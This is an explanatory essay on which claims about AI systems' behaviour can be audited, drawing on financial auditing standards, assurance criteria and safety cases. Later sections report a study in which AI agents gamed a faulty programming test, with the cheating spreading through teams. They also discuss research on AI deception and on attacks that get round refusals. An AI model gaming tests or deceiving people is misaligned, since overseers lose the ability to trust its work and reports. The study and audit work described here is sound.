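# What claims about an AI system's behaviour can actually be audited

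## What does a financial auditor do with a claim?

In an audit, an independent examiner checks someone else's statement against standards known beforehand and reports in writing how far readers can rely on it. In a financial audit, the most familiar kind, an outside accountant gives an opinion on the accounts a company publishes each year. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems also publish statements about how those systems behave, and pressure is growing for independent checks of them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month.

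A claim is a statement about an AI system's behaviour that its maker or operator offers as true. Three claims are common, and different enough from one another to serve as test cases:

1. Refusal coverage: the system declines, or safely redirects, a stated share of a defined class of harmful requests.
2. Absence of hidden capabilities: the model cannot do some dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, even when a skilled person tries hard to draw the ability out.
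3. Policy compliance: the system behaves as the company's written policy lays down.

The word "system" can refer to a model or to a product built around one. A model is the trained core, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Customers usually use a model through a product, in which the company has added standing instructions, filters that screen requests and answers, and links to other software. The model and the product can behave differently, since a filter may block a request that the model alone would have answered. Some products let the model take a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, and feed each result back to it. Engineers call this kind of system an agent.

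A refusal is an output that declines a request. An evaluation is a test in which somebody gives the system prepared inputs under set conditions and scores the outputs. A grader, either a person or another model, decides whether each output counts as a failure. This can be hard to decide, for example when the output is a polite warning followed by half the requested recipe.

*Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), calls financial audit "an obvious referent" for checking such claims. In the US, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the rules by which companies draw up their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), another private body, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, writes the rules for auditors and inspects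 their firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees both. Management therefore makes a claim under rules it did not write, and the auditor checks it under separate rules that neither of them wrote. Several commenters to the NTIA wanted a board like the PCAOB for AI auditors.

### One claim, five assertions

Suppose a furniture maker's accounts show that customers owe it $10 million on 31 December, an item accountants call accounts receivable. The directors claim that the accounts as a whole are fair. No single procedure could establish this, so the auditor tests assertions, the separate statements that would all have to be true for the claim to hold. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, sorts assertions into five categories.

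The first is existence or occurrence, meaning that the customers owed the money on that date and the sales behind the debts took place. The auditor can check this by writing to the customers. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which governs such letters, the auditor should choose the debts, send the requests and receive the replies directly, so that nobody at the company can alter them. A form on which the customer fills in the amount may give better evidence than one with the amount already printed, though fewer customers return it. If no reply comes, the auditor can look for a later payment or for the carrier's shipping papers.

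Completeness means that everything that belongs in the total is included. Valuation or allocation concerns amounts. A bankrupt customer's debt may exist in full but be worth very little. Rights and obligations requires that the company hold the right to the money, which it would not if it had already sold the invoices to a bank. Presentation and disclosure concerns how items are labelled and described. A loan to a director, for example, does not belong among sums due from customers.

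Any one of the five can fail while the other four hold, and evidence for one is often useless for another. A customer's signed letter supports existence but doesn't show whether the customer can pay. The PCAOB allows an auditor to use a different set of categories, provided that it is good enough to identify the ways in which the accounts could be seriously wrong. This matters to anyone who wants to use the method outside finance, because "rights and obligations" has no obvious meaning for a chatbot, but one can ask how each part of almost any statement could be false.

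### The direction of a test

Auditors test existence and completeness in opposite directions. To test existence, the auditor picks a debt recorded in the ledger and looks for the customer who owes it. The auditor cannot test completeness by starting from the ledger, because a sale that a clerk never entered is not there to pick. The auditor could write to every customer in the ledger, get a perfect reply from each, and still know nothing about the missing sale.

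Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, an auditor looking for omitted items samples from another source where those items do appear. For unrecorded sales, the auditor could take a delivery from the shipping documents and look for the matching entry in the books. For unrecorded purchases, the auditor can work back from payments the company made after the year end. The method depends on such a source existing. Furniture shipped from a warehouse has delivery papers, but an event that leaves no trace outside the company's own record is much harder to find.

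### Evidence, and two kinds of test

The auditor needs "sufficient appropriate" evidence. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and the quantity needed rises with the risk that the accounts are wrong. Appropriateness is its quality, which means it must be reliable and relevant to the assertion in question. The PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same poor type cannot compensate for its poor quality.

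The reliability of evidence depends a great deal on where it came from. A knowledgeable outsider is generally a better source than the company's own files, an original document is better than a copy, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that comes through somebody else. An auditor who uses information the company produced should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the safeguards around it. Asking employees is never enough by itself. Watching employees work shows the auditor only one moment, and people may do the job differently when watched. Auditors are also supposed to be somewhat unpredictable. The PCAOB's *AS 2301*, on how to respond to risks, recommends unannounced procedures, changes of timing, and tests of items that would ordinarily be too small to attract attention.

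In a substantive test, the auditor checks whether a number is right, such as whether this customer owes $40,000. In a test of controls, the auditor checks whether a procedure inside the company operated. Suppose the furniture maker requires a second clerk to match every invoice with a shipping document before anyone records the sale. The auditor looks first at the design (would the matching, done properly, catch a false sale?) and then at the operation (did a competent clerk do it all year?). Repeating the match independently ordinarily gives the strongest evidence, followed by inspecting the paperwork, watching the clerk do the matching, and asking staff about it.

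Tests of controls and substantive tests cannot simply replace each other. The PCAOB expressly forbids an auditor to conclude that a control works just because the auditor found no wrong numbers, since perhaps nobody tried to record a false sale that year. Nor does a failed control prove that a number is wrong, because a payment that lacks the required approval may still be proper. For significant risks, the auditor must run substantive tests however good the controls look. For some assertions, substantive tests alone are not enough. If the records exist only in electronic form and somebody could alter them unnoticed, the auditor has to test the controls that protect them.

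People forget steps, so hardly any control operates every time. Before testing a control, the auditor sets a tolerable rate, which is the highest failure rate at which they would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests that 5 percent or less might be reasonable when the auditor wants high assurance from the sample, and 10 percent or more when other tests will also provide assurance.

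### How wrong is too wrong?

Accounts can contain errors as long as none is material. An error is material if it would change a reader's decision. Under the US Supreme Court's test, which PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* repeats, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

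To plan an audit, the auditor has to express materiality as an amount of money. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* requires a specified amount for the accounts as a whole and a lower limit, the tolerable misstatement, for individual accounts, since several small errors can add up to a large one. A small illegal payment can still be material if it could bring a large liability, and so can a small misstatement that somebody made on purpose. The PCAOB acknowledges that it is ordinarily not practical to design procedures to find misstatements that are material only because of their nature. This is tolerable in accounting because a search for large errors will find much of what investors care about. The gap is more serious when the claim concerns an AI system and a single answer among millions could do the damage.

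An auditor can reach a wrong conclusion through sampling risk or nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than checking every item would, and it increases as the sample gets smaller. Nonsampling risk covers every other cause. For example, the auditor may choose a procedure that cannot reveal the fault, such as writing to recorded customers to find unrecorded ones, or may fail to notice that a document is false. Checking every item removes sampling risk but leaves nonsampling risk unchanged. The PCAOB, in the wording in force until 15 December 2026, holds that good planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. This strong claim presumably rests partly on long experience with the procedures.

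Auditors may also pick out items because they look suspicious, and often should. But this is not sampling, and the PCAOB does not allow them to project the results to the rest of the population, where "population" means all the items the conclusion is about.

### The audit risk formula

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. PCAOB's *AS 1101* traces it to three components, and a common model multiplies them:

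audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone an assertion is to material error before any controls are applied. Control risk is the risk that the company's controls will fail to prevent or catch such an error in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will also miss it. The auditor can only assess the first two, which depend on the company, but can reduce detection risk by doing more or better work.

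Suppose the auditor of the furniture maker will accept an audit risk of 5 percent. They set inherent risk at the maximum, 100 percent, and judge that invoice matching would stop a material error about half the time, which makes control risk 50 percent. Detection risk can then be no higher than 0.05 / (1.00 × 0.50) = 0.10, so the auditor's own procedures may miss a material error at most one time in ten. If the matching turns out to be ineffective, control risk rises to 100 percent and the limit on detection risk drops to 5 percent.

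The sampling standard further splits detection risk between broad comparisons, such as checking whether this year's debts look plausible given this year's sales, and detailed tests of individual items. If the comparisons would miss a material error 30 percent of the time, then in the original case the detailed tests can miss it up to about 33 percent of the time (0.10 / 0.30), so a fairly small sample might be enough.

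The arithmetic is less reliable than it looks, because the inputs are judgments and multiplying them makes sense only if the risks are independent. The PCAOB cautions that the model is not meant to include every factor, and assumes for this purpose that nonsampling risk is negligible. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that the auditor's test could not have revealed the fault.

### How strong a conclusion?

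An auditor never offers certainty. The two standard levels of assurance are reasonable, which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute, and limited, which is lower. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information, defines both. An auditor who wanted to give a formal opinion on an AI claim could start there. At either level, someone measures the subject against criteria, the benchmarks for that engagement. The standard's requirements are written for attestation engagements, in which someone other than the auditor, such as the company itself, does the measuring. The auditor then concludes whether the result is free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring too. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work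 and accepts a greater risk of being wrong, but the result must still raise the reader's confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". If the auditor can reach neither level, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, they must decline to give a conclusion or resign.

*Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives sample wording for each level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states that in their opinion management's assertion "is reasonably stated". With limited assurance, the auditor writes that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the assertion is materially misstated. How much a reader should rely on the limited-assurance statement depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked, so the ICAEW advises describing the work in plain English in the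 report.

Limited assurance is also easier to justify for some subjects than for others. A reviewer checks a company's half-year accounts only lightly, but has usually audited the same company's full accounts recently and knows its controls. The accounts also come from double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in two places, so an error in one tends to show up as a mismatch with the other. The ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee has worked out on a spreadsheet. There may be no second set of entries to reconcile and no familiar trend to compare with, and the company may have devised the criteria itself. A file of evaluation results from an AI company can easily have all three weaknesses.

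## What must a claim specify before anyone can check it?

An auditor has to decide whether to take a job before testing anything. ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, lists preconditions for taking it, and three of them directly concern the claim. The subject matter must be appropriate, which means the auditor can identify it and measure it consistently. The criteria must be suitable and available to the report's readers. The auditor must also expect to obtain enough evidence to support a conclusion. The remaining preconditions are a sensible division of roles, a written report and a "rational purpose" for the job.

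If one of these is missing and the parties cannot fix it, the auditor must decline the work unless a law requires it. If a law does require it, the report must not mention ISAE 3000. Asking for limited assurance, a weaker conclusion, does not help, because subject matter that is unfit for reasonable assurance is also unfit for limited assurance. An auditor who finds too little evidence for reasonable assurance must not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

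Claims about AI can lack the evidence an audit needs for fairly ordinary reasons. The standard expects less objective evidence for claims about the future, such as how a model will behave next year. Records may also be missing because the company deleted them on schedule or hired the auditor too late. If a company erases user conversations after 30 days, any claim about last spring's conversations will be very hard to check, even if the company isn't hiding anything.

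### Five tests of criteria

Suppose a shop claims that its chatbot answers refund questions well. ISAE 3000 sets five tests for the criteria used to judge such a claim. Criteria are relevant if the results help readers make their decisions, which a count of words per answer would not do. They are complete if they omit nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. A checklist covering politeness and speed fails if it ignores whether the refund was correct. Criteria are reliable if different auditors would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances, so "a helpful tone" probably fails. They are neutral if they are free from bias, which rules out scoring only the conversations that customers praised. They are understandable if the intended readers can make sense of the results.

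Under the standard, vague descriptions of expectations are also not suitable criteria. ICAEW guidance treats a law or regulation as vague if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it. Management must then write down how it applied the rule and why, and that document becomes part of the criteria. The ICAEW also gives an example of how widely reasonable choices can differ. One company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, another by repeat purchases within three months.

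Auditors may normally presume that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to the readers and come from either a law or a recognised expert body with an open process. They cannot presume this of criteria that a company designs for a particular claim. Claims about AI systems' behaviour will often rely on company-designed criteria, since few of the behaviours in question have established ones.

### Two adaptations to AI

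In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) take their criteria from outside the audited company. They all work for BABL AI, a firm that sells such audits. In their "criterion audit", an independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The criteria are verifiable conditions, and the system must satisfy all of them, so a good result on one cannot make up for failure on another. Each criterion must let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the audit can obtain.

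The method also requires public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and publication of at least part of the results. The auditor learns what the system is and how the company uses it, reviews the company's documents against each criterion, checks that the documents are truthful, and publishes a report and a certificate. The auditor may test the system directly or verify the company's own tests. Lam and colleagues built their detailed procedure on verification, and used it to write criteria for New York's law on bias in hiring software. They acknowledge that AI auditing has no agreed set of outcomes comparable to the four defined types of opinion in financial auditing. A "pass" from an AI auditor may therefore be hard to interpret.

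Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, start from a single claim about an agent in use, which the operator may be judging by its own policy. For them the claim is auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. the policy, and which version of it;
2. the actions and the period covered;
3. the records that would settle the matter, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them;
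4. the decision rule.

Zhao and colleagues adapt this list from ISAE 3000. The policy is the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. Naming who wrote the records is more specific than anything in the standard's preconditions. It matters for agents because an agent often writes the only log of its own actions, and a reader needs to know who could have altered or omitted an entry. Checking what an agent did also requires a record of its run, since a settings file shows only what it was able to do.

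### Supported, contradicted, undecidable

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one action in scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

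Because the claim covers "every" message, contradicting it takes less evidence than supporting it. Suppose an agent sent 400 messages in March. If one of them broke the policy, the claim is false, whatever the other 399 records show and even if half of them are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs a satisfactory record for each of the 400 and some evidence that the agent sent no others. If 399 records are good and one is lost, the verdict is undecidable.

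When the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval, an auditor can contradict the claim only if the log that should record it is complete for the period. Otherwise the approval may have been given and its record lost.

A claim about a rate can be true despite some failures. A claim that a system refused at least 99 percent of 10,000 particular requests, for example, is false only if at least 101 were not refused. An auditor can support the claim by confirming 9,900 refusals, without reading the other 100 answers, but they still have to know that there were 10,000 requests.

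The three verdicts are not assurance opinions, because they leave out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence. Zhao and colleagues have also not tested the method in practice. Without materiality, the rule for universal claims is severe, since a trivial failure counts as much as a disastrous one. An operator who finds this unreasonable can state a tolerable failure rate in the claim, where readers can see it.

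### Whether the measured thing is the right thing

A claim can meet Zhao and colleagues' definition and still measure something useless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Two auditors would always agree on the count, but it would have nothing to do with safety. The measure lacks construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The tests of relevance and completeness partly address this problem. But financial auditors rarely have to ask whether the dollars a customer owes are a good measure of the customer's debt, while auditors of AI systems constantly face the equivalent question.

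*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. For example, a test that counts harmful answers to medical questions may support a claim about medical answers of that kind, but a claim that the model is trustworthy needs much stronger evidence because it goes far beyond what the test measures.

How much an auditor must show depends on what the claim is about. If it is about what the test measures, the test must cover the relevant cases and the result must carry over to the setting where people will rely on it. If it is about something else that can be measured, the score must also predict that. Claims about an abstract quality, such as reasoning ability, are harder to support. The score should agree with other measures of the same quality and should not simply track a different one, such as memory. Stanford HAI's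 *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers based on this work, reduces the process to three questions: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match?

Benchmark papers often leave this work undone. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from leading research conferences. Most of the papers (78.2 percent) defined what they measured, but 47.8 percent of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review may have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which an auditor of a company's claims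 is quite likely to encounter. The reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper.

### Four claims, rewritten

"Our model is safe" fails immediately. One auditor could test for bomb recipes and another for bad medical advice, and each could say that they had examined safety. Adding "under our safety policy" helps only if the policy contains rules that somebody can test. A version that might pass is:

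> Before release on 1 November, version 4.1 of our model scored below the danger threshold on each of the twelve tests in version 3 of our published safety policy. An outside laboratory ran the tests and holds the logs.

One score at or above a threshold contradicts this claim, and twelve below support it. But the original claim was about whether using the model would lead to harm, while the rewritten one is about twelve tests on past dates. It leaves out any harm nobody wrote a test for and everything that happens after release. It also depends on the assumption that a score below the threshold means little danger, and whether that holds is a question of construct validity.

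"It refuses 99% of harmful requests" sounds better because it has a number in it. Chouldechova and colleagues show how little the number fixes. They study the attack success rate, the share of attempts to draw out bad behaviour that succeed. Such a rate has no definite meaning until somebody says what counts as success, which requests it covers and in what proportions, and under what conditions people send them. Somebody must also say whether each request gets one try or counts as a success if any of fifty tries works. The grader is only a stand-in for the judgment that really matters, which might be an expert's ruling on whether an answer broke the company's policy. With these things settled, the claim could read:

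> Between 1 and 7 November, version 4.1 of our model in the public app refused or safely redirected at least 99 percent of the 10,000 requests on list H. The auditor sent each request once, in plain English, and kept the answers. Two trained graders applied rubric 2, and a request counted as a failure if either found a usable harmful answer.

The original claim seemed to cover any harmful request. The new one covers only the requests on list H, leaving out other languages, disguised wording and repeated attempts. Whether the claim is neutral depends on who compiled the list, since a list of crude requests would produce a flatteringly high refusal rate. Even a high rate may not show that the app is safe, because an app that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100 percent. Most studies in this field equate refusal with safety, though Chouldechova and colleagues note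 that researchers increasingly question this.

"It does not deceive users" is the hardest of the four, partly because people disagree about what deception is. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) summarises the dispute. The traditional definition, "to cause to believe what is false", seems too broad because it includes honest mistakes. Other definitions cover omissions, or speakers who do not know that what they say is false.

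If the company settles on intentional deception, it then has a problem of evidence. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), language models readily play roles, and it is hard to attribute beliefs and intentions to them, particularly in simple conversations. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, set out the general form of the difficulty, though their subject is AI systems that judge people. Let *o* be everything an observer can record, and let *z* be something hidden, here the model's intention. Let *q*(*z* | *o*) be any theory of how likely each intention is, given the record. Then

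p_q(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

and summing over all possible intentions gives back p(o), whichever theory one started with. Rival theories of the model's intentions therefore fit the record equally well. More transcripts give a better estimate of p(o) and do nothing to choose between the theories. For that, one needs a new kind of evidence or a further assumption that somebody can defend.

The company could retreat to behaviour. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), researchers asked a model a complex question and then a simpler one that depended on the same fact. They treated an inconsistency between the answers as a sign that the first did not express what the model believed. A claim on this pattern might be:

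> Version 4.1 of our model answered the harder question wrongly and the easier one correctly in at most 1 percent of the 2,000 question pairs in set D. The auditor asked the questions between 1 and 7 November and kept the answers.

The claim no longer covers intention or misleading people by omission. A model that gave the same false answer twice would pass, while one that got the hard question wrong and the easy one right would count as deceptive. The claim can pass the five tests only if the company presents it as a claim about consistency and drops the word "deceive".

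Existing research does not support a company's claim that its model never deceives. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence of the eight properties they examined, but they rated it only "weakly plausible", partly because the models may have been matching patterns in artificial prompts. That rating describes the strength of the evidence for deception and does not show that deception is absent.

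"A person approves every external email" is much easier to check because it concerns events that can leave records. Zhao and colleagues' version covers emails with attachments that one firm's agent sent to outside addresses in March 2026. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, a signed-in person must first have approved a permission naming the recipient and the exact file. The auditor needs three logs, one written by each of the agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway. This version leaves out emails without attachments, and one approval can cover a whole batch. Checking it also cannot show whether the person understood what they were approving, which many people would consider part of what "approves" means.

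### Precise but trivial?

All four rewritten claims are narrower than the originals. A critic could object that precision makes a claim checkable only by making it trivial, and that the company will then advertise the audit as if it covered the original claim. Lam and colleagues concede a similar point, that if the legal requirements are too restrictive, the criteria may become a checklist exercise that fails to achieve the law's purpose. They also warn that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win clients.

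A narrow claim can still be useful. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an imperfect measurement can support a smaller claim, and that discarding it because it cannot support a large one loses information. A law firm whose agent sends contracts to clients would learn something from the email result. Precision also makes omissions visible. A reader can notice that a test is missing from the list of twelve safety tests, but cannot tell from "our model is safe" what was left out.

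Under the assurance standard ISAE 3000, criteria that a company designs for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report. When suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the auditor can report on that part, but may need to say that the report does not cover the rest. The auditor may also have to consider what the company has chosen not to report. The standard gives the example of a company that wants assurance on its environmentally successful programmes while more significant ones are doing worse. An engagement is also more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended readers helped choose the criteria.

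Mukundan and colleagues argue that a narrower claim should permit only a narrower use. In their proposed "Validity Case", an institution states the claim it relies on, the evidence for it and the limits of its application. If the evidence falls short, the institution must narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions based on it.

These rules restrain the auditor's report much more than the company's advertising, and they have little force where auditors are free to ignore the standard. The reply also works better for some claims than for others. Much of a firm's worry about its outgoing mail is about emails with attachments, so the narrower claim answers much of the original question. But a reader who wanted to know whether the model means to mislead them learns almost nothing from a consistency score.

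## Can a claim about behaviour be split into assertions and put back together?

Four of the PCAOB's five categories of assertion (existence, completeness, valuation and presentation) have counterparts in behaviour. An auditor of an AI claim can replace the fifth, rights and obligations, with the period for which a result holds.

For a test result, existence means that somebody ran the test and got the reported answers, and that the system tested is the one customers use. An auditor can check the first condition from logs or by running the test again. The second is rarely an issue in accounting, where an auditor would not use one customer's reply as evidence about another, but AI companies often carry results over from one version to the next. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, tests of Muse Spark Contemplating without safeguards could not rule out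 "high risk" in chemistry and biology. Meta checked that the safeguards it had validated for an earlier version, Muse Spark, still worked, and relied on those.

Completeness applies less well to behaviour than to accounts. The number of sales is finite and every sale is in the past, so an auditor can use shipping papers to look for sales missing from the accounts. For behaviour, completeness means that the test covered the cases that matter, and most of those are requests nobody has sent yet. An auditor can find out whether the company reported every test it ran, for instance by comparing the report with the server logs, but has no records of requests that nobody has thought of.

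For a claim about an AI system's behaviour, the valuation assertion is that the measured rate is accurate. If the furniture maker's customer later pays $40,000, the payment largely settles what the debt was worth, but nothing comparable settles whether an answer about growing bacteria was harmful. A grader has to judge that using a written rubric, and a different rubric could give a different rate for the same answers.

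Accountants include time in the assertion of existence, since assets exist at a given date and transactions occur during a given period. Readers of a balance sheet know that it describes 31 December and may be out of date by March. The present tense of "The assistant refuses" makes it sound as if it holds today. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important condition is no longer met.

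Presentation probably carries over best. The company should disclose the test conditions, such as whether its filters were on, how many attempts each request got and how often the system also refused harmless requests. But accounting rules specify each required disclosure, whereas Brundage and colleagues find that public information about AI systems rarely includes precise test conditions.

### Refusing to help with biological weapons

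Suppose a company claims that its assistant refuses to help make biological weapons. Companies do publish similar claims. For example, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the remaining chemical and biological risk from the model in Meta's assistant as acceptable. For the refusal claim to hold, at least seven things would have to be true.

| Assertion | What would have to be true | Can an auditor test it directly? |
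|---|---|---|
| Version | The tested model, instructions and filters are the ones customers use | Yes, with access to the company's servers and records |
| Category boundary | A written rule separates help with biological weapons from ordinary biology, and draws the line in the right place | Partly: whether experts apply the rule alike, but not whether the line is right |
| Request set | The test requests represent the ways people would seek such help | No, experts have to judge |
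| Grader accuracy | The grader rarely passes a harmful answer or fails a harmless one | Yes, against experts' readings of a sample |
| Rate | Under stated conditions, the system refused or safely redirected at least 99 percent of the requests | Yes |
| Access channels | The result holds wherever people can reach the model | Yes, for each channel the auditor knows about |
| Period | Nothing since the test date has changed the result | Only by testing again, and never for the future |

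The category boundary is hard to draw because a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker need much of the same knowledge. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes 542 test prompts that biologists wrote and sorted into three tiers of risk. SecureBio thinks developers should restrict the narrow, most dangerous topics, open a middle tier of risky biomedical research to verified researchers, and let everyone ask about the rest. The right response to a middle-tier prompt depends on who is asking, so an auditor cannot tell from the text alone whether a refusal was correct. An auditor could give 100 borderline prompts to two panels of experts and count how often the panels agree. Frequent agreement would show that the rule is clear, but the panels could still agree on a line that lets dangerous requests through.

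Graders make mistakes even when they look for something well defined. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used a program to flag cases in which AI agents had cheated on programming tasks. In the first experiment its precision was 0.78, so 22 of every 100 flagged cases were false alarms. After a revision, precision rose to at least 0.994 in the next six experiments. Precision doesn't measure how many cheats the program missed, so Vaid also had other language models read a random tenth of the unflagged work. An auditor of refusals would likewise have to sample the answers that the grader passed.

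False alarms distort a measured failure rate most when real failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the grader wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990, it adds about 20 false failures to the 10 real ones. A true failure rate of 1 percent is then measured as about 3 percent.

The access channels matter because people may reach the same model through an app, other companies' products, or an API, which lets other software send it requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests, including under common techniques for getting round refusals, while still answering harmless ones. It distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. An auditor needs this distinction because a filter on one channel doesn't protect another channel that lacks it.

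The period matters because, as SecureBio found, the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most of the models it tracked were steady, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of harmless biology prompts to about 57 percent. Anyone relying on an October result for harmless prompts would have been wrong in November, though the change doesn't show that the model became less strict about dangerous prompts.

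The list of seven could be longer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) breaks down a similar claim and includes two assertions that the table lacks. One is that the people who attack the system in the test are more competent, on average, than the novices who might misuse it. The other is that the model behaves in the test as it does in use.

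### Why the parts may not add up

A financial auditor can recombine the parts because they are all measured in money. If the furniture maker's receivables are $30,000 too high and its stock is $20,000 too high, its assets are $50,000 too high, and the auditor can compare that figure with the materiality threshold. Double-entry bookkeeping also links the accounts. A clerk who invents a $50,000 receivable has to make a matching false entry, usually a $50,000 sale, and an auditor could detect the fraud through either one.

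Behavioural failures have no common unit. An answer that helps somebody grow a fairly harmless microbe and one that explains how to make a pathogen spread more easily each count as one failure, so an auditor can learn very little about danger from the total. There is also no second set of entries to check the failures against. An auditor could check that the filter received as many requests as the app sent, but matching counts would not show what the answers contained.

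The assertions can also fail together even when each looks fine alone. Suppose experts find the grader 99 percent accurate on requests in plain English. The company then runs a test that includes disguised requests, and the grader marks 99 percent of the responses as refusals. The auditor may have good evidence for the grader and a correctly calculated refusal rate, and still not know how many disguised requests succeeded, because nobody checked the grader on those. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by treating a part or a simplified picture as enough to judge the whole.

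Parts of a system can also change each other's behaviour, and Vaid shows how large the effect can be. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, and preregistered the design and analysis before starting. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected value, so every correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault.

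When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of submissions, each automatically labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. In another experiment, a reviewing model approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

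Even small differences in the instructions changed how often agents cheated. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence, which told them that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents who got that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who did not get it.

The 7 percent cheating rate was a sound measurement of agents working alone under particular instructions, but it was a very poor guide to how the same model behaved in a team. An auditor who assumed that agents act independently would expect about 7 in 100 to cheat, whatever their teammates had done.

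It is less clear how far this extends to refusals. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About 16,000 of the agents used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents given a second problem in the large networks cheated. The study therefore gives an auditor good reason to test agents together if customers will use them together, but its figures can't be applied to requests about pathogens.

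### Safety cases

The main alternative to a list of assertions is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace and car makers, among others, now use them too. A safety case starts with a top-level claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. At every branching, it must also include an argument that the smaller claims together establish the larger one. A reviewer can challenge that argument separately. A reason for doubting any step is called a defeater.

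Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to advanced AI in six steps:

1. Define the whole system, including its software and staff, and where the company will use it.
2. List the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody will steal the model.
4. Divide the system into subsystems.
5. Assess the risk from each subsystem acting alone.
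6. Assess the risk from subsystems acting together.

They also sort safety arguments into four kinds: that the system is unable to cause the harm, that outside controls would prevent it, that the system is trustworthy enough not to cause it, or that credible AI advisers vouch for the system. The claim about biological weapons could use two of these, since a filter is an outside control and refusal training is meant to make the model itself trustworthy.

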